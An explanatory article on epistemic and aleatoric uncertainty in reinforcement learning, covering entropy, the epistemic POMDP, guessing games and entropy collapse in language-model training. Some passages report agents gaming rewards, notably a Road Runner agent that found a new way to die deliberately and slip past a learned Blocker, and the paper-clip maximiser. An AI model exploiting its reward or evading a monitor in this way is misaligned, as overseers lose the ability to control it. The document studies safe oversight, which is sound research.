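# Epistemic uncertainty and whether reinforcement learning agents can recognise their own harmful actions

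## Policies, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play Atari games, suggest drug doses for patients in intensive care and train language models to solve mathematics problems. Training gives the agent a way to choose actions, but the basic method gives it no way to notice that an action it has chosen is bad. For that, it would need some record of its epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from having limited information. People often confuse this with randomness in the agent's actions, partly because both are expressed as probabilities and partly because people use words like "confident" and "certain" for both.

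### States, actions and values

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy world that illustrates the basic terms. The world is a grid two squares high and six wide. The agent starts at the left of the bottom row, and a cliff lies between it and the goal. Along the edge, wind pushes the agent downwards with a probability of 20 per cent, whichever way it tries to go. The agent's square is the state, a move is an action, and the reward is a number that follows each move, positive for reaching the goal and negative for falling off.

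The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward is worth. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route is worth more. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at the next step.

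A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It is deterministic if the same input always gives the same action, and memoryless if it uses only the current state. Many agents store a value estimate, Q(s, a), instead of a policy. Q(s, a) is a prediction of the return that follows action a in state s. These agents then follow the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate.

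In Q-learning, a common way of training such estimates, the agent takes a step, receives reward r, lands in a new state s′, and nudges its old estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The second term of that target comes from the agent's own estimates, so an error about one square can spread to the squares that lead to it. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network for the estimates, outputs only an average value for each action and no measure of uncertainty. A value of 5 based on ten thousand visits therefore looks the same as a value of 5 that the network has extrapolated to a square it has never seen.

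### What policy entropy measures

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For two actions, the maximum is 0.693 nats, when both are equally likely. Entropy falls to 0.325 when one action has a probability of 0.9, to 0.056 at 0.99, and to 0.008 at 0.999. A deterministic policy has zero entropy.

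In a language model the actions are tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, and the same formula applies to each next token. Writers on the subject often treat low entropy as confidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a low-entropy model as "certain, committed, deterministic", and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) takes smaller entropy to indicate higher confidence. This shorthand is fine if it means only that the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the model's choice is well founded.

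Murphy compares two standard methods for turning value estimates into a random policy, using a problem with two actions. The first, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. At ε = 0.1 the split is 95 to 5 and the entropy is 0.199 nats in every state, including states the agent has never visited. The second, the Boltzmann policy, makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a "temperature" set by the designer. At τ = 1, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 give a split of 45 to 55, estimates of 4 and 6 give 12 to 88, and estimates of 1 and 9 give practically 0 to 100. The Boltzmann policy's entropy therefore depends on the gap between the estimates and on the temperature. Neither method takes into account how much evidence supports the estimates.

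### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) comes from chance in the world, such as the wind at the cliff, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. To create epistemic uncertainty, Festor and colleagues used a second grid, seven squares by seven with no wind, and kept almost all experience of the central square out of the training data. Their method, which estimates the two uncertainties separately, flagged that square as epistemically uncertain. They argue that a doctor should take high aleatoric uncertainty in a treatment recommendation as a sign that the patient's course is hard to predict and needs watching, and high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the recommendation itself is unreliable.

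For an agent that does not know which environment it is in, the law of total variance splits the uncertainty about its return into exactly these two parts:

Var(G) = E[Var(G|M)] + Var(E[G|M])

M is the unknown environment, and the agent's posterior is the probability it gives each candidate M after seeing its data. The first term, the aleatoric part, is how much the return would vary from one episode to the next in each candidate, averaged over the candidates. The second term, the epistemic part, is how much the expected return differs between candidates. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, calculate both for environments with a finite number of states by counting observed transitions, drawing candidate environments that fit the counts, and solving each one exactly. With unlimited data the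 epistemic term goes to zero, but the aleatoric term may not.

Two coins illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. One coin is known to be fair. The other has an unknown probability of heads, and before any tosses every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

| Coin | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
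| Known to be fair | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Unknown bias, no tosses yet | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Unknown bias, after 5 heads in 10 tosses | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.019 |
| Unknown bias, after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.250 | 0.2498 | 0.0002 |

In every row the total is the same and the best forecast for the next toss is 50 per cent, so a forecast for a single toss cannot show which row an agent is in, but forecasts about several tosses can. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two agents. The first models a coin that lands heads two times in three. The second gives a probability of two thirds to a coin that always lands heads and one third to a coin that always lands tails. Both put the chance of tails on the next toss at one third, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it one third.

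The distinction is less clear than the table suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that whether the toss counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model one is using, since one could predict it with enough physics. Whether more data could reduce the uncertainty also depends on which data the agent collects. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case that amounts to two boxes and a hidden switch. The first box shows random coin flips whatever the switch does, and the second shows the position of the switch. An agent that only ever opens the first box can collect a million observations and be no less uncertain about the second, though a single look into the second would remove that uncertainty. An agent that has settled on one route through its world may similarly remain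 uncertain about everything off that route, however much data it collects.

A posterior covers only the hypotheses that were included in the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that acting optimally on one's beliefs does not show that those beliefs match reality. An agent can calculate that it has very little epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong.

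### Random without ignorance, ignorant without randomness

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who works out a deterministic policy can beat it every time, so a sound player picks each move with probability one third. This policy has an entropy of 1.099 nats, the highest possible for three actions, yet an expert who plays this way lacks no knowledge that matters. Against any opponent, the player wins, loses and draws with probability one third each. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the variance of the payoff is 2/3. All of it is aleatoric, because randomness in the player's own moves also counts as chance. The epistemic term is zero because the expected payoff is zero against every opponent.

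The reverse case needs only a greedy agent in an unfamiliar state. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a problem with a single unknown action. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives either +2 or −2, and all the other actions give slightly less than 1. The agent does not know which reward action 2 gives. Suppose it has never tried action 2, and its network happens to estimate the action's value at 1.5. The greedy policy then takes action 2 with probability 1, so its entropy is zero. If the two possible rewards are given even odds, the epistemic variance is 4 and the aleatoric variance is zero.

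In the same problem with a hundred actions, a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1 is almost uniform if its estimate for action 2 is 0, the average of that action's two possible payoffs. Its entropy is close to the maximum, and it picks action 2 about 0.4 per cent of the time. Nearly all of its randomness is spread over actions whose payoffs are already known. O'Donoghue and colleagues used this example to criticise a popular family of methods that add an entropy bonus to the reward and describe the result in the language of probabilistic inference. They show that the "posterior" these methods produce generally bears no close relation to the agent's actual probability that an action is best.

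Sometimes randomness does reflect ignorance. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) works through an example in which two states look identical but call for opposite actions, so a memoryless agent may do best to choose between the actions at random. Valdettaro and Faisal likewise show that when the environment is unknown, the best memoryless policy can be random, although in a fully known environment some deterministic policy is always optimal. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, so its behaviour varies as much as its beliefs do. But the agent calculates its uncertainty first, and the randomness follows from it. An observer who sees only the action probabilities cannot infer that uncertainty from them, since a temperature setting could have produced the same spread.

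### Three ways for an action to be bad

An erroneous action is bad by the agent's own objective, and the agent takes it because its value estimate is wrong. The guess of 1.5 for action 2 leads the agent to make this kind of error whenever the true payoff is −2. Uncertainty about the value estimate would reveal the error, and the epistemic term in the variance split measures that uncertainty. Practical methods often approximate this term by the disagreement among an ensemble of several separately trained models.

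A harmful but rewarded action is one that the reward favours but the designers would reject. Murphy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that earns reward for making paper clips and turns the world into a factory for them. Its value estimates may be accurate, and more experience would only make them more so. Valdettaro and Faisal treat the reward as known, as is common, so their epistemic term covers only uncertainty about how the world responds to actions. That term can fall to zero even when the reward is badly wrong. To notice this kind of harm, an agent must be uncertain about the reward itself, with more than one hypothesis about what the designers wanted.

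A self-destructive action ends or permanently disables the agent's ability to act or learn. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) notes that robots with little experience can damage or destroy their own equipment. Mathematically, the result is usually an absorbing state, one that leads only back to itself with zero reward, which can be better than continuing. If the agent loses one point per step and the goal is twenty steps away, wrecking itself on the first step scores −1, while reaching the goal scores −20. So a self-destructive action may be an error, or the reward may favour it. An agent can correct ordinary mistakes over repeated attempts, but it learns nothing after destroying itself. Its uncertainty therefore has to be about outcomes that cannot be undone, and has to be in place before the first attempt.

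### What it means to recognise a harmful action

Here, an agent recognises a harmful action, of any of these three kinds, if it has a signal that is available before the action, is higher for harmful actions than for harmless ones, and can change the agent's choice. This requires neither awareness nor a concept of harm. A smoke detector wired to a sprinkler would qualify within its own domain, but not if it sounded all day or were disconnected from the sprinkler.

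The middle condition is harder to meet than it looks. Charpentier and colleagues sensibly ask that epistemic uncertainty be greater in environments very different from the training ones, but most unfamiliar things are harmless. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues get closer. They give each state and action a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent's model fits there, and they count an outcome as an "exploration risk" only if confidence is below one threshold and the outcome's utility is below another. But the agent also has to estimate the utility, and its estimates are worst where confidence is low.

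The usual measure of how well a signal separates good cases from bad is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked several uncertainty measures token by token while five fairly small language models worked on problems. They then trained a classifier to predict from these curves whether the final answer would be right. On school mathematics it reached an AUROC of 0.807 for the best model, and 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone. Token entropy by itself reached 0.788 for one model, so entropy can carry information about error even though it does not measure ignorance. On a set of logic puzzles, however, the classifier did little better than chance for two of the five models. The experiment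 also covered only wrong answers, which are erroneous actions at most, and the classifier was separate from the models, so a bad reading did not stop any of them from finishing the answer.

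## What a deterministic policy can and cannot notice about its mistakes

A deterministic policy can avoid a harm without estimating its own uncertainty if it met something similar in training. In unfamiliar situations, it may keep repeating the same mistake even though each repetition lowers its reward. This happens mainly because the agent acts on a single guess about the world and keeps no memory of how that guess turned out, and less because the policy is deterministic.

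### Harms met in training

The simplest protection is a low value estimate. After a Q-learning agent loses a point by stepping into lava, its estimate for that step falls and it chooses another. The agent has to step into the lava at least once for this to work, and what it learns may not carry over to a new map.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) measured how much of what agents learn in training carries over to new environments. They trained DQN agents on five-by-five grids, each with one lava square (reward −1) and one goal (reward +1), and then tested them on new grids. Agents with perfect records in training still walked into lava on the new grids, even after training on 1,000 different ones. Agents that could not find the goal could have wandered harmlessly until the fifty-step limit, but many ended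 in the lava.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Another approach is to train a second model that can veto the agent's actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a scheme in which a human watches the agent and blocks catastrophic actions, while a program records each decision. A table of blocked actions is enough in a small environment, but a large one needs a classifier trained on the recorded decisions. The classifier replaces the human once it passes a test on examples it was not trained on. It can prevent every catastrophe only if it recognises every catastrophic action, including those unlike any in its training data.

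In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human oversight of agents learning three Atari games. They counted three outcomes as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A human watched a new agent for four and a half hours, blocking each catastrophic action and substituting a safe one. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the human and oversaw the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set its threshold for blocking low to miss as few dangerous actions as possible, so it also blocked some harmless ones.

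In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes, while agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where agents often discover that dying at a precise moment lets them replay part of the first level, which earns more points than the second. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that presumably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in that data and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

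For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents with a large penalty for each catastrophe but without blocking any of their actions. These agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time but never stopped causing them. The researchers attributed this to forgetting, since an agent that avoids a danger stops seeing examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3.

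One experiment separated the effects of forgetting and randomness by measuring how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophe. While training continued, a deterministic policy made 0.079 attempts per episode, compared with 0.012 for a stochastic one. With the network frozen, the deterministic policy made no attempts, while the stochastic policy still made 0.003 per episode.

The scheme also took a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimated this time by multiplying the time per label, the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and the number of frames the human has to watch for each catastrophe. In Pong that came to 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or about four and a half hours. A more careful agent takes longer to supervise because it attempts catastrophes less often. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, a human would have to watch for about 110 days to collect the same 120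 examples.

In all three games the agent could still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. The same was true of the lava grids, where disaster follows one step after the bad move, and a similar classifier helped Kenton and colleagues to reduce catastrophes. Such a classifier does not help when an action makes disaster unavoidable many steps before it happens. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent that jumps at the wrong moment lands in lava several steps later and can do nothing about it in mid-air. The researchers found no significant reduction in catastrophes when they combined several agents in CoinRun, although this had worked on the grids.

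Classifiers for today's computer-use agents also struggle when the danger depends on the situation. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested "guardrail" models that judge each action before the agent carries it out. The best one correctly classified 79.9 per cent of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The researchers also set 45 complete tasks in environments that contained a hazard, such as files that a careless agent might overwrite. An agent completed 37.8 per cent of these tasks unsafely without a guardrail and 33.3 per cent with the best one, a difference of two tasks.

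A monitor can also look inside the policy. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of robot-control networks into interpretable features, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". If the second is active without the first, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early. A monitor that read these features detected one policy's failures with an AUROC of 0.991. So a policy that outputs only an action may still contain information about its coming failure. However, the policy did not use that information to correct itself, and the monitor had to learn from past failures which patterns to look for.

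### An agent that repeats the same wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, studied an agent that is wrong about something new. They turned image classification into a game in which the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing, from the standard FashionMNIST dataset, and picks one of ten labels. The episode ends with a reward of 0 when the agent guesses correctly. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent has to guess again about the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses.

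They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as the cause of the result, they gave the agent experience of every possible guess for every training picture before training began. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step.

The agent repeats a wrong guess because its state is the picture, which stays the same after the guess. Its ten value estimates therefore stay the same too, and the greedy policy picks the same label again. The lost point counts as a reward, but rewards change the network only during training. Training could not have taught the agent to recover either, because once it has learned the label of a training picture, the best policy guesses correctly the first time.

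Ghosh and colleagues compared this DQN agent with two variants. One makes the same first guess and then picks labels at random. The other always picks the label that a classifier ranks highest among those it has not yet tried. When the first guess is wrong, the DQN agent loses 20 points, the agent that guesses at random loses about 8.8 on average, and the agent that eliminates labels loses at most 9 and usually fewer.

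This flaw would not show in ordinary image classification, because the classifier guesses only once. Its best policy is to choose the most likely label, regardless of how likely the others are. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that supervised learning can generalise well without explicitly accounting for epistemic uncertainty, but reinforcement learning cannot.

### The epistemic POMDP

To explain the failure, Ghosh and colleagues treat the agent's ignorance as a hidden part of its environment. Reinforcement learning usually models an environment of states, actions and rewards as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state, just as a poker player cannot see the opponents' cards.

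The construction starts with a prior P(M), the probability of each possible environment M before training. Training supplies data D, and updating the prior on these data gives the posterior P(M|D). Now imagine that each episode begins with a draw of one environment from the posterior. That environment stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent sees its states but not which environment it is. This imaginary game is the epistemic POMDP. A policy's score in it is its average return over the draws:

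J_po(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D)

Here J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this score equals the policy's expected return in the real environment after training, if the prior describes how real environments are distributed. The policy with the highest score is therefore the best one to deploy. An agent that sees every pixel in front of it can still face a partially observable problem, because it cannot see which of the plausible environments it is in. In the guessing game, the true label is hidden.

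There is only one real environment, so the uncertainty in this construction is purely epistemic. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on this idea and contrasts it with meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent prepares for tasks that really do differ. It also notes that the best policy in a POMDP usually needs memory, and that the recurrent neural networks normally used to provide it have trouble retaining information for long.

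### A worked example with three labels

Suppose the posterior for a picture gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each wrong guess scores −1, with no discounting. An agent that tries each label in turn, from most to least probable, makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3, and two with probability 0.2. Its expected score is −(0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = −0.7.

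A memoryless agent cannot eliminate anything, so the best it can do is choose at random with well-chosen probabilities. If it picks label y with probability π(y) and y is correct, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average. Averaged over the posterior p, that gives

expected wrong guesses = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

This is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). For the three labels, the guessing probabilities are 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. The table compares this policy with others under a limit of 100 guesses.

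| Policy | Memory | Entropy of each guess (nats) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, likeliest label first | Yes | 0 | −0.7 |
| Random, in proportion to √p | No | 1.081 | −1.90 |
| Random, in proportion to p | No | 1.030 | −2.00 |
| Random, all labels equally likely | No | 1.099 | −2.00 |
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | No | 0.291 | −14.0 |
| Always the likeliest label | No | 0 | −50 |

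The best and worst policies in the table both have zero entropy. The fixed guess loses no points when it is right and 100 when it is wrong, and with no limit on guesses its expected loss would be infinite. Making guesses exactly as random as one's beliefs, by choosing each label with probability p, does no better than ignoring the beliefs. The square-root rule does slightly better because it tries unlikely labels more often than in proportion to p.

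### When one plausible world is not enough

Ghosh and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy is optimal in a plausible environment but terrible on average. In one, the agent has two actions, "stay", which always gives a reward of 0, and "switch", whose reward depends on which of two worlds the agent is in. Switching gives 1 each time in the first world, which has probability 0.99, and, say, −199 each time in the second. An agent that assumes it is in the more likely world will always switch, which is optimal with probability 0.99 but on average loses one point per step, or 100 points in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Choosing at random loses half as much, and always staying loses nothing. Increasing the penalty in the unlikely world can make the average loss arbitrarily large.

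An agent that remembers its rewards could do much better. It would switch once, then keep switching if it had gained 1 point or stay for good if it had lost 199. Its expected return is about 97, the highest available, yet it takes a 1 per cent chance of losing 199 points. If that loss stood for a wrecked robot, the agent would learn which world it was in too late to act on it.

In another case, an agent can stay or choose between two switches. In world A, the first switch gains 1 point and the second loses 2. In world B, these outcomes are reversed. If both worlds are equally likely, each switch loses half a point on average, so a memoryless agent should always stay, even though staying is not the best policy in either world. If we trained an expert for each world and let them vote, neither would ever vote to stay, although averaging their value estimates would give the right answer here.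 Similarly, waiting, checking and asking for help can often be the best choices for an agent that does not know which world it is in, even when an agent that did know would never choose them.

Adding randomness everywhere fails too. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a tree of left-or-right choices with the goal at either the far left or far right of the bottom row. After a wrong ending, the agent starts again at the top. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. In a tree 20 levels deep, a 10 per cent chance of a wrong turn at each lower level cuts that to about 7 per cent, and choosing at random throughout cuts it to about one in a million. Randomness is useful only at the top, where the agent does not know which way to go, but an entropy bonus also adds it at the other 19 levels. In the guessing game,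 an entropy bonus can produce exactly the square-root policy, but only if the rewards happen to match the posterior in the right way.

The researchers built a training method from this analysis, LEEP, which links several policies so that they act alike.

### Is determinism to blame?

These examples show that a deterministic agent can still doubt. Elimination is deterministic because the same picture and the same list of failed labels always lead to the same next guess. Always staying, the cautious policy in both switching problems, is also deterministic. More generally, if the agent can use memory, at least one of the best policies in a POMDP is always deterministic.

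The DQN agent in the guessing game has no memory of what it has tried and no alternative hypotheses weighted by how likely they are. With three labels, an agent that remembers its failed guesses but doesn't know which labels are likely tries them in random order and scores −1. An agent with the right probabilities but no memory scores −1.90 at best. An agent with both scores −0.7, and an agent with neither, which always gives the same label, scores −50.

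With memory alone, though, the agent can notice a mistake only after making it. To notice one beforehand, it needs the probability that each label is right. Suppose it can ask a person for the right label but loses 0.6 points by doing so. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, guessing by elimination loses 0.7 points on average, so the agent should ask before making any guess. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, guessing would lose only 0.07 points on average, so it should guess. A policy that asks whenever guessing would lose more points on average is deterministic, but it can still doubt, because weak support for its best guess changes what it does. This rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often each label turns out to be right.

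Determinism matters when an agent has no memory. A deterministic policy will then repeat a mistake for as long as the state stays the same, whereas a stochastic policy will eventually take the right action if it gives that action some probability.

Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to learn to correct its mistakes. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when an agent trains as if it knew its environment, a deterministic policy that never backtracks is optimal. Making an error and then correcting it takes extra steps, so the best policy reproduces the answers it found in training. The paper then considers a small tree with four equally likely answers, where the agent learns whether each answer is right when it reaches it. A policy that ignores this feedback finds the right answer with probability at most one quarter, while one that rules out each failed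 answer always finds it. Each extra level of the tree halves the first policy's chance of success but doesn't affect the second's.

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models to switch strategy when results contradicted their predictions. On mathematics problems, these models needed up to 50 per cent fewer tokens than models trained with a standard method. How often a model reconsidered its reasoning did not correlate strongly with how well it performed, so frequent reconsideration in a transcript is not good evidence of useful doubt.

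### When memory does not help

A language model in a conversation has a kind of memory, because its input includes everything written so far, but it may still fail to use that memory. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with one attempt allowed per problem. They then gave it five attempts at each problem and told it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70 per cent of the problems it never solved, it gave exactly the same answer all five times. The DQN agent behaved similarly, but its input did not include its failed attempts. When Liu and colleagues included the "try again" messages in training, success over several turns rose by up to 14 per cent.

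A record of a failed action can even make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small language models on tasks that involved calling software tools or repairing programs. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write a particular wrong action before trying it, and again after the transcript showed the action and the resulting error message. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not mention success or failure, the increase was nearly as large. 83 per cent of the effect came from having the text of the failed action in the transcript, where the model could copy it.

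Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model's input was then the same as before the mistake, and a deterministic policy made the same mistake again. Replacing the failed action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to much larger models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also found that language models repeat earlier mistakes, and do so more as a conversation grows longer, but that training on artificial mistakes made them better at recovering.

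### Whether the behaviour survives further training

An agent that has learned to act on what it finds out may later stop doing so. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) examines what happens when developers average several policies or continue training one. Galozy puts an agent in the same situation twice, with different information in its memory, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. The total, d, is 0 if the memory makes no difference and 2 if the agent acts completely differently. The DQN agent in the guessing game has d = 0 because it gives the same label however many times it has failed.

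Averaging policies can remove the behaviour entirely. Suppose one agent goes left after signal A and right after signal B, while another does the reverse. Each has d = 2, but their average goes left half the time whatever the signal, so it has d = 0. This pair is extreme because one agent responds to the signals backwards. In general, averaging can never raise d above the weighted average of the original policies' d values.

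Galozy illustrated the drawback in a small gridworld where the reward was in one of two places and the agent could check which. An agent that always went to the same place did well while the reward was there 90 per cent of the time, and badly once Galozy cut that to 10 per cent. An agent that checked first did about equally well in both conditions.

Continued training can erode the behaviour more gradually. Galozy considers an agent that needs its memory to tell a common situation from a rare one. Suppose training on the common situation pushes the agent towards ignoring its memory with a strength of at least k, and training on the rare one pushes back with a strength of at most L. Then d falls whenever the rare situation's share of training is below k/(k + L). If L is nine times k, the threshold is 10 per cent.

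To test this, Galozy trained agents with recurrent networks to see a signal, get through a delay full of distractions, and act on the signal from memory. The two signals were equally common at first, and d rose above 1.90. Training then continued with one signal more common than the other. d ended at 1.94 when the common signal made up 60 per cent of episodes, 1.85 at 90 per cent, and 1.37 at 98 per cent. At 98 per cent, reward on the common signal stayed close to the maximum while performance on the rare one fell, so the loss would have been hard to detect from average reward. Networks with up to four times as many hidden units did no better. The environments were tiny, the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and Galozy does not claim that such erosion is inevitable.

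## How reinforcement learning drives policy entropy down

The DQN agent in the guessing game was deterministic by design. A language model starts out choosing each token partly at random, but reinforcement learning usually reduces this randomness, which entropy measures. If nothing is done to maintain entropy, most of the drop tends to happen early in training. Once entropy is low, the model rarely tries the alternatives that could show its usual choice to be wrong.

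### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent samples an action and makes it more likely if it did better than the policy's average, or less likely if it did worse. The advantage measures this difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average return from state s under the current policy. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is therefore zero. The update is

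θ ← θ + η E[A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of action a fastest. The expectation is over actions sampled from the policy, so the agent learns about an action directly only by taking it.

Many developers of language models use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in that answer. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight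 wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Why entropy falls

A language model computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only relative changes matter, a fact that *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) uses in its derivation of the entropy change. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

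∂H/∂z_a = −π(a) (log π(a) + H)

The average log-probability is −H, so the bracket measures how far this token's log-probability lies above the average. Raising the logit of a likely token lowers entropy, and raising that of an unlikely token increases it. Multiplying each derivative by the change in its logit and adding up the results gives, to first order,

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz_a)

The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely are also the ones whose logits rise most.

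The next step is to work out how training changes the logits. In the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, each logit moves by η times the advantage. That gives the usual form of the result:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a))

In the ordinary policy gradient, each logit moves by ηπ(a)A(a), so π(a)A(a) replaces A(a) in the covariance. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents both versions. Both versions assume that each state has its own logits, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for every state.

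A policy that gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.5004 nats. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. If the likely action is the better one, the average reward is 0.8, and the advantages of the likely and unlikely actions are 0.2 and −0.8. If the unlikely action is better, the average is 0.2 and the advantages are −0.2 and 0.8, in the same order. The table shows one natural-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1.

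| Better action | Covariance | Predicted entropy change | Actual entropy change | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likely one | 0.222 | −0.0222 | −0.0223 | 0.816 and 0.184 |
| The unlikely one | −0.222 | +0.0222 | +0.0220 | 0.784 and 0.216 |

With the ordinary policy gradient, the first update would lower entropy by only about 0.007.

Entropy therefore falls when the policy already favours the better actions. Cui and colleagues argue that pretrained language models start out this way, because they tend to give higher probability to correct answers. But the formula contains no term for how often the agent has tried an action, or for whether the reward is right. If a flawed reward favours a harmful action that is already likely, entropy falls just as fast.

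### How fast it falls

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Their experiments covered four reinforcement learning algorithms. On average across 11 runs of 2,400 steps, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, 94 per cent of the fall and 93 per cent of the gain had occurred.

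The researchers found that a simple curve fitted the relationship between entropy and accuracy:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

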